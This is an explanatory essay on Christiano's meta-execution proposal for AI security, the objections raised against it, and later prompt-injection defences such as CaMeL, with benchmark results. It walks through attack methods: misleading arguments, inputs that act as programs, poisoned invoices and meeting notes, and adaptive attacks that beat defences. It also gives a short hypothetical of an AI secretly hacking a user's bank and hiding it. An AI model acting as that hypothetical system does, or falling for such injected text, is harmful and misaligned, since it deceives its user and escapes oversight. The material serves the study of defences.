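Suppose a run has 1,000 messages, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of containing the phrase, and a single appearance ruins the run. About 9.5% of runs then fail, and a perfect majority vote among three independent runs reduces the failure rate to 2.5%. But if the attacker can raise the chance per message to one in 1,000, 63% of runs fail, and the vote raises the failure rate to 69%. Randomness therefore helps only if it keeps the attacker from making a run more likely to fail than succeed.

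Meta-execution can't help if the phrase that makes the agent fail is too common to avoid. Christiano thinks an agent that failed on "one more" would not be secure enough to start with.

Reading everything letter by letter would also be very slow, but he doesn't think a single round has to split the input that finely. One round could split a long message into sentences and give each agent one sentence. The next could make the handling of sentences more secure by splitting them into words.

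### An argument more convincing than it should be

Splitting text into words does not protect against a misleading argument, because the agent must eventually judge whether the argument is sound. In Christiano's second case, an agent's beliefs usually become more accurate when it hears arguments from people, but an intelligence much more capable than a person might produce arguments that could convince it of almost anything.

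To resist them, the copies would have to judge the argument without any one of them reading all of it. One copy might see only "Does [x] follow from [y] and [z]?" and decide how to answer it. It could ask other copies what kind of claim each part makes, whether the argument uses its terms consistently, and whether similar arguments have led to false conclusions.

A bad argument shows how this can go wrong:

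- Nothing is better than a fair contract.
- This contract is better than nothing.
- Therefore, this contract is better than a fair contract.

A copy might see the premises as "[m] is better than [n]" and "[k] is better than [m]", and correctly reason that [k] is better than [n]. But the copy that put the first premise into this form was wrong to use the pointer [m] for "nothing", which is not the name of a thing in that sentence. Someone reading the whole argument would probably notice the mistake immediately, but the abstract form makes the argument look valid.

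Christiano tests for a bad evaluation by asking whether the agent would still think it should have been persuaded if it fully understood how it had reached its conclusion. If the agent reviews a record of the steps and remains convinced of a wrong conclusion, either a single step was wrong, as with the contract, or the agent misjudged whether the steps together justified the conclusion. Another round of security amplification might correct the first kind of error by splitting the faulty step further.

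The second explanation leads to what Christiano calls a fixed point. An argument might convince the agent, and so might a record of how the agent evaluated it, a record of how the agent evaluated that record, and so on. Further rounds would not stop such an argument, so attacking the system would never be harder than finding one.

Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack, since the agent would accept it for reasons it approved of on reflection. But reflection may not correct an agent's mistaken reasons. Suppose training has left an agent too willing to believe anything that cites a court ruling. It accepts a false claim because the claim cites a ruling, then reviews its decision and again finds that reason good enough. Every copy shares this standard, so having more copies review the decision doesn't help.

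He thought a simpler failure was much more likely, in which agents cannot evaluate arguments in pieces and have to read them directly. Ought describes a command that puts a record of the whole computation behind a pointer so that other copies can review it, but warns that copies with limited views may find reasoning about a large computation as hard as solving the original problem.

### An intuition that cannot be broken down

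Sometimes a person answers a question by intuition and can't explain it further. Christiano's third case is an agent with many such intuitions, most of them sound but some badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about torture might upset someone so much that they give an irrational answer. An attacker could try to make an important decision depend on that question.

Splitting can change how the group uses the intuition, even though it can't break the intuition itself into parts. Christiano suggests asking the question in many randomly varied forms and comparing the answers to a range of similar questions. Other copies could look for reasons to distrust intuition in this case without considering the question directly. The group could also treat the reaction as evidence, not as a final answer. For example, if a thought experiment makes an agent feel that some action is extraordinarily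 important, that feeling is a reason to consider the action but not enough to justify it.

Variation works if the failure depends on details that differ between variants. If the intuition has an independent 30% chance of being wrong on each variant, a majority over 11 variants is wrong about 8% of the time. If the intuition is wrong more than half the time, adding variants makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

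Christiano questions whether an intuition that survives all these checks should still count as a weakness. As with the fixed point, this leaves out the possibility that the agent's considered view is wrong. A user who disagreed with that view would still want protection from it.

### Experiments with limited views

Christiano considered it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving the agents' good intentions, but he thought people could start to find out by playing the agents themselves. He had tried this for part of a summer in a programming project called *dwimmer*. A user typed questions in near-ordinary English and taught the system how to answer them, using commands much like those in ALBA. The system stored what it learned in a database, and a new copy of the software could do almost nothing. Christiano described *dwimmer* as a rough prototype.

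The experience made him significantly more optimistic about meta-execution, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the near future. He gave no measurements, so this is one researcher's impression.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to testing the case of the misleading argument. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert, made clearly true or clearly false claims about them, and wrote an argument supporting each claim, including the false ones. Other experts chose quotations from the review to rebut each argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

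| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Intermediate claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Judges with limited views could therefore reject most false arguments, but only by also rejecting more than half of the true ones. The table also overstates how well the method worked, because the researchers chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. With another reasonable rule, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones on the longer arguments. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

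For eight of those nine false claims, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their immaturity. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation could convey this. The limited view helped cause this mistake, since someone who read the whole review would probably have avoided it.

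Ought had earlier limited people's time instead of what they could see. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems, relying on notes and code from earlier volunteers. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug persisted to the last of 41 volunteers. But each problem got only 72 minutes of work on average, and the volunteers were new to the method, so the result doesn't show that the method can't work.

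AI models have done better with a similar arrangement. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long input outside the model, which at first saw only a short excerpt and basic facts such as the input's length. The model then wrote programs to search the input, split it and send the pieces to other calls. With one level of calls, the model that received a piece read it directly. With two or more, it could store its piece outside and divide it again.

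The table gives scores out of 100. In the first task, the model had to sort questions by type and combine the results, so almost every line mattered. In the second, almost every pair of lines mattered. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls.

| Task and main model | Model alone | Stored input, no calls | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
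| Pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Lines, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |

Dividing the input made GPT-5 more capable, and on pairs each extra level helped. Adding a second level made Qwen3-Coder score lower than it did alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent programming mistakes, which spread through the additional calls. Reliability amplification is supposed to prevent errors from accumulating in this way.

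These results are encouraging evidence that models can work with limited views, but they don't measure security, because the researchers did not test attacks. The main model could also still print parts of the input and read them. Other recent designs hide less of the input. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the first call reads the user's whole prompt, and each later call sees only its own subproblem and returns only an answer.

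Christiano had proposed a more direct test of security, which none of these experiments carried out. Researchers would choose a simple idea and have a person play every copy. An adversary would then write inputs designed to expose that person to the idea, and the researchers would check whether the person could still make good decisions without ever encountering it.

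## Objections to meta-execution and what became of the proposal

In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) lists Wei Dai ($5,000), Eric Langlois ($3,000) and William Saunders ($2,000) as the winners. All three had written about what goes wrong, or becomes harder, when each copy of an agent sees only a small piece of the task.

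### Skills that cannot be split

A fluent translator can turn a French sentence into English without being able to explain how. She learned from examples, and she can use what she learned only by reading a sentence and seeing what translation comes to mind. Dai pointed out that such a skill may work only on whole sentences. If each copy of the translator saw a single word, the copies could not use most of her knowledge.

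Christiano accepted this and proposed splitting tasks anyway. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the agent might know no French and could only suggest using a dictionary. He described it as an impoverished overseer that could answer only the billion most common questions. He had earlier estimated that in about five years, ten people looking for attacks could do the equivalent of testing a billion random questions.

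Christiano bet that this agent would still be universal, meaning that enough copies of it could solve arbitrarily hard problems. The copies would not know French, but they could learn it from books, databases and people, and keep notes for later copies. They could not solve problems that required knowledge they had no way to get. Outside sources can also mislead, so the system would have to weigh the value of each source against the risk of consulting it. He thought this would at least separate that risk from the problem of training the agent.

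If the agent is universal, its answers to simple questions form what Christiano calls a core for reasoning. Someone could write them all down in a giant table, and enough lookups would produce reasoning of any sophistication. Nobody has found a small core of this kind. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use a core that researchers understood, and otherwise it would use a messier one learned from people.

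Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to doubt universality in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). Suppose a neural network plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, run it from there, and repeat. This stops helping once running the original network for longer would no longer improve its play. AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas a group of agents without an outside score has to rely on its own judgment of its progress.

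Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time.

### What splitting a sentence would cost

In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano sketched how a group might work out the meaning of a 20-word sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Dai had chosen the sentence for its subtle ambiguity. It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined children tended to be restless.

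One copy considers every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks other copies what each part could mean, then asks which combinations of meanings are plausible. The other copies do the same with their parts until they reach single words.

Without shortcuts, each extra word triples the number of questions about phrases, so a 20-word sentence needs 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion. The sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so storing the answers would avoid most of this work. Even so, Christiano thought the group would have to investigate much further, perhaps by searching a large database for similar constructions, to find the second meaning, which a careful reader might notice in seconds.

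Distillation is supposed to offset such overhead, because a trained model can learn to answer the smaller questions directly. But those questions may be harder to learn than the original task. In 2018 a model could learn to translate by training on pairs of sentences, but no model could learn enough linguistics to translate by analysing grammar. Current language models can do both, which weakens the example but not the general point. Another example from the discussion is predicting a property of a molecule, which a model might learn from measurements even though simulating the molecule's quantum mechanics step by step could be far too hard for it.

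Christiano replied that the group could use whatever pattern the ordinary model would have found, without having to simulate anything. Sometimes nobody would know why the pattern worked, and developers would then need a separate argument that relying on it was safe.

### Cooperativeness as a skill

Dai (2018) argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that being cooperative may be a skill like translation. A helpful person forms a picture of the user, interprets the request in light of it, and balances the request against the user's values and need to stay in control. Much of this is intuition that the person could not write down, and it may work only when they can see the whole request.

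Dai expects a group of copies that each interpret part of a request to be too literal and to misread requests without realising it. Suppose a manager asks the company's agent to "settle the chair bill", which lists 120 chairs when only 100 arrived. Someone who knew the situation would pay for the 100 or ask what the manager meant. Copies that interpret "settle" and "the chair bill" separately may see nothing unclear and pay for all 120.

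The group could try to learn about helpfulness from people outside it, but this brings back the original problem. Asking them long, complicated questions may corrupt them, so that the group learns a corrupted idea of helpfulness, but it may not learn enough by asking only short ones.

Dai also asked why developers would use people, or models of people, to follow such small and literal instructions when they could write an ordinary program. Christiano replied that a person who sees only small inputs is still much more flexible than hand-written rules, and that amplification could turn a program far too slow to run into a fast model.

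Part of the disagreement was about what "corrigible" means. Dai described an AI system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence. In his view, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to stop it. He argued that an agent can avoid deliberately obstructing the user without knowing everything the user cares about, and that the user can correct such an agent's other mistakes. Dai later added a note saying that he had used "corrigible" differently from Christiano. Christiano called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive objection".

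Christiano's distinction answers only part of the objection, because recognising deliberate obstruction also takes context. A copy that receives the question "How can we stop [x] from happening?" can't tell whether [x] is a power cut or the manager cancelling a payment. It could look up what [x] refers to, but everything extra it reads gives an attacker another chance to influence it.

Saunders suggested preparing the people who play the copies. The restriction applies to what they read during a run, so beforehand they could study AI safety and learn a manual on splitting tasks, while testers looked for questions that cause them to make mistakes. His prize-winning post, *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018), explains that narrow views require researchers to solve hard problems before they start, including how to split tasks. He had previously imagined copies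 with wide views, which avoid some of this work but seem too easy to attack.

### An input that works as a program

Langlois argued that an input could take control of the whole group without corrupting any copy. Meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given suitable input and enough time and memory. The copies could imitate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. They would keep the tape behind one pointer and the machine's position behind another, then apply the rules one step at a time.

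Suppose a fraudster's invoice has small print that defines a set of codes and explains how to calculate the amount payable from them. One copy reports that code 7 refers to line 12. Another reports that line 12 is an instruction to add two figures and move to line 30. Every copy answers its own question correctly, but together they run the fraudster's program, which outputs an instruction to pay.

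Designers could try to build a group that can't do this, but Langlois noted that systems often become Turing complete by accident. On common processors, the instruction that moves data is enough by itself to perform any computation. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code to a program makes it run fragments of its existing code in a new order. Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be vulnerable to a similar attack. Limiting the number of operations would not prevent it, because a harmful program can be short.

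Turing completeness becomes dangerous if the group treats the result of a computation as a decision instead of a claim to check. A spreadsheet can perform very complicated calculations that a supplier has put in a file, but this doesn't allow the supplier to move the company's money. Langlois's argument therefore shows that a group can be unsafe even if every copy stays uncorrupted, but not that every useful group can be successfully attacked. Christiano described the argument as an intuition pump for why security amplification may be harder than it seems.

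Saunders added that developers might have to accept that such inputs exist and hope they are hard to find or rarely work. But narrow views could make them harder to notice. A copy that only looks up line 12 has no reason to wonder why the invoice contains a system of codes, as someone reading the whole invoice might.

Narrow views help only if corrupting individual copies is the main danger. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 fraudulent invoices would corrupt any copy that read them in full, and the other 900 work as programs. A single agent that reads whole invoices notices 800 of the programs, so 200 fraudulent invoices get through. A group with narrow views resists the 100 corrupting invoices but notices only 300 of the programs, so 600 get through. If 900 invoices were corrupting and 100 were programs, the same detection rates would let about 911 past the single agent and 67 past the group.

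### Well-behaved parts, badly behaved whole

Yudkowsky also argued more broadly that it is a mistake to conclude that a group has good intentions because its members do. He thinks the philosopher John Searle made the same kind of mistake in a thought experiment where an English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The replies that come out read like those of a Chinese speaker, but Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. The man's preferences don't carry over to the system, since he can't use it to order food he likes without knowing what the characters mean.

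Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain how agents who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, would together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. The agents might succeed by carrying out steps that none of them understood, but then none of them could tell whether the result served a good purpose.

Christiano replied that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. In his view, a system turns against its user because something inside it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together, which would defeat the purpose. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be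 split up, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

His own example of harmful optimisation is a group that works out what the user wants and then asks which action is best by that standard. In the discussion with Dai, he explained that the second question could be changed from "What behaviour is best according to these values?" to "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" The group then no longer takes its description of the user's values as final, and can ask the user or wait for a correction.

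The same care would have to extend to every subquestion. If the task is to make toast, a copy that asks for the fastest method should also ask about its drawbacks, and the copies that devise the method should look for drawbacks as they work. If a plan includes a step that would take away the user's ability to intervene, the copies should recognise that step as bad. Christiano thought a group could probably work this way but was not sure, and he said he did not know exactly what rules its members should follow.

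Christiano also worried that harmful ideas might spread within a group, and one entry for the prize describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker gives an early agent a slightly distorted picture of the world. The distortion makes no difference to the simple tasks the agent performs, so testing the agent might reveal nothing wrong. Many rounds later, when the system is far more capable, the distortion begins to influence its behavior.

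### Refutations and costs

Langlois and Yudkowsky refute the simplest version of meta-execution, in which developers only have to keep each question small enough to be safe. Developers would also need rules for how copies may combine their answers, and Christiano could describe such rules only through examples. None of the objections proves that meta-execution is impossible.

Losing skills like translation mostly makes the scheme more expensive, provided the agent is universal. During the prize discussion, Christiano said he wanted the cost of safety to become a smaller and smaller share of the total as AI systems grew more complex. He would be pessimistic if a safe system always cost several times as much as an unsafe one, and he would consider the scheme doomed if the extra cost grew faster than the cost of the unsafe system.

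Dai's argument about cooperativeness could mean that meta-execution cannot work. Meta-execution needs questions that are small enough to be safe but large enough for a copy to judge what the user would want. If no question is both, adding more copies will not help. Seeing only part of a review misled the judges in Ought's film-review experiment. But those judges could not ask to see more, as copies in meta-execution can, so the experiment doesn't show that the problem is unavoidable.

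### Christiano's later view

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, writing that the basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. He gave no reason in the note.

He came closest to explaining the note in the prize discussion, where he wrote that an earlier comment, apparently by Dai, had ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification and forced him to lower his goals, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. The comment may have been the translation example, which he credited to Dai and which led him to accept that the system would lose some abilities. If so, "on its own" could mean that splitting has to be combined with some way of relearning the lost skills. The objections about groups would also explain the note, so his reason remains uncertain.

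A reader later asked in a comment on the republished proposal why people rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more. The reader had found only one passing mention in three years, and wondered whether the problem now seemed unimportant or too hard, or whether there were too few researchers. The only person who replied did not know, but said the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well. This repeats Yudkowsky's objection, and a single reply is weak evidence of why other researchers lost interest.

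## Language-model systems that separate untrusted text from decisions

While discussion of meta-execution faded, computer security researchers separately developed a related idea. They began to design agents in which the model that decides what to do never reads the text that might mislead it.

These systems are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read as data. For example, small print can make a company's agent approve an invoice, or an email can tell an assistant to forward its owner's messages to a stranger. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before they insert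 anyone's text. But a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of words, and ordinary language has no grammar that keeps them apart.

Many defences try to recognise malicious text or train the model to ignore it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's test of twelve such defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Training does make attacks harder, but in one test on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

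### A planner that cannot read and a reader that cannot act

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between a planner model, which receives the user's request and can use tools such as email, and a reader model, which processes untrusted text but has no tools. The reader stores its results under names such as "email-summary-1". The planner can use that name to have the summary displayed without receiving its text, much as a copy in meta-execution can pass on a pointer.

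In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner never sees the notes, so they can't add a step to the plan. But the reader has to find the address in them, so anyone who can alter the notes can make the reader return a different address. The assistant would then email a private document to a stranger, even though it followed the correct plan.

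Their system, CaMeL, addresses this weakness. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Ask the reader for the document's name.
3. Ask the reader for Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.

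| Part | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request and the available tools | Write the program |
| Reader | The notes and a question about them | Return a value in a fixed format, such as an email address |
| Interpreter | The program, every value and where each value came from | Carry out a step, block it or ask the user |

The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its label, so the address is as untrusted as the notes. Each action also has a rule. The rule for sending email might be that the user must trust the recipient. If the user has already approved Bob's address, the interpreter sends the document. If a stranger's address has replaced Bob's, the interpreter stops and asks the user, so an attacker who fools the reader can still fail to get the document.

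The rules don't catch everything. If someone edits the notes to name a different file that Bob is allowed to read, Bob gets the wrong file. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing without looking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure how much an agent can do without asking, as well as how many tasks it completes.

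### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, with 629 test cases that contain attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes an earlier completion rate of 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

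Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger loss when they ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which lets the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before anyone has read it. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
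| CaMeL, rules off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, rules on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With so few tasks, each figure could be off by about 20 percentage points or more, but CaMeL's rules lowered the scores by similar amounts for the two models.

Separating the planner from the reader stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. With CaMeL's rules off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and with the rules on, none of 588 did. In two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed an action that no plan for the user's task would include. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and the rules would matter more against attackers who concentrated on corrupting values within the plan.

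Two of the five successes came from a task where the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that looked up each instruction and called the matching tool, so anyone who controlled the file could control the agent. Langlois had warned that meta-execution could fail in this way, because an input can act as a program without corrupting anyone who processes it.

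Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The planner had approved the use of that file in advance. Without that approval, the rules would have blocked the false payment, but they would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill.

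Labels can also miss information. CaMeL labels a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. Garby and colleagues closed such gaps in Randori's interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that a plan without advance approvals cannot get around the rules, provided the developers have labelled the data sources correctly and put the checks in the right places.

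### When the plan has to change

A planner that never reads the data can't adjust its plan to what the data contains. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a checkout page might contain a helpful instruction to log in first, which the agent must follow to finish the purchase.

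CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main test. It also let no attacks through, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that allows changes to the plan after a model has checked them, completed 30% of the tasks and let through fewer than 1% of the attacks.

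Giving a model this role gives attackers another target. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an attacker who adapts to each one. They found that CaMeL was the most effective overall, but that it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Another approach is to plan for everything that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add an action, but could mislead the model reading the screen and so steer the program into a branch the attacker preferred. Foerster and colleagues tried checking that model's answers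 with an independent model, but this offers no guarantee, because an attacker may be able to fool both.

### Design patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting what each agent can do, so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any harmful action, and describe six ways to do this.

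| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any data | The contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
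| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's results without seeing them | The reader's results |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The step that comes before the removal |

The map-reduce pattern is closest to Christiano's proposal, because no model reads more than one document. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a malicious file that gets included in the email, but could have achieved the same by submitting an ordinary invoice. The malicious file cannot affect the answers about other files.

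The patterns leave more room for attack when tasks are more complicated. An assistant drafting a reply to an attacker's email may have a secure plan, but an instruction hidden in the email could still lead the model that reads it to put confidential information in the reply. Asking the user to approve the draft helps only if the user can spot what is wrong with it.

Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that, when it was published, no mainstream agent harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern.

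*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds to these systems a way to check a plan against the rules before running it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked definitions of what such defences achieve. *SPA* (2026) points out that the planner usually reads descriptions of its tools, so a malicious description could mislead it before any other data arrives.

Protecting each agent separately may also fail to protect a group. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that when agents that each use CaMeL delegate work to one another, an attack that reaches one can change what another does. The second agent may treat the first agent's message as a trusted request even though untrusted text has shaped it. Yudkowsky's objection that a group need not inherit its members' good behaviour therefore applies here too.

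### What this evidence says about Christiano's proposal

Christiano's basic idea was that text cannot influence a decision made by a copy that has not read it. CaMeL applies this to choosing actions, and the AgentDojo results show that it can work on realistic tasks. The same results show that separation has little downside when the planner can set out every step in advance, but can make a task impossible when the next step depends on the text's content.

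CaMeL assumes that the model reading untrusted text may be fooled and uses ordinary code to limit the damage. Christiano instead wanted a group of model copies to understand the text correctly and give a good answer, even when no single copy could safely read all of it.

Suppose the company rebuilds its invoice agent with a design like CaMeL's. The planner writes a program that pays a bill if the reader judges it correct. Misleading small print can't add another payment, and a rule can ensure that the money goes only to the supplier's usual account. But the small print can still make the reader judge a bill for 120 chairs correct when only 100 arrived, and the program will pay it. The company could prevent this with a rule that caps the payment at the agreed price per chair times the number of chairs in its own delivery record. That rule works regardless of the reader's judgment, but it covers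 only cases someone has anticipated. Christiano wanted protection for decisions that nobody can reduce to such a rule, such as whether to accept a supplier's explanation for the missing chairs.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request, whereas meta-execution hides even the question behind a pointer. CaMeL is not designed to prevent harm from text alone, so a poisoned document can still cause it to give the user a false summary.

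These experiments therefore leave most of Christiano's hopes for meta-execution untested. CaMeL's reader sees the whole of the notes, so its results don't show whether many copies could understand a passage that none of them reads in full, or judge an argument one piece at a time. The researchers also didn't train a new model on the protected system and repeat the process, as Christiano proposed, to see whether attacks became many times harder to find with each round. If no rule covers the reader's answer, a sentence that reliably misleads the reader will work as often as it would against a single agent.
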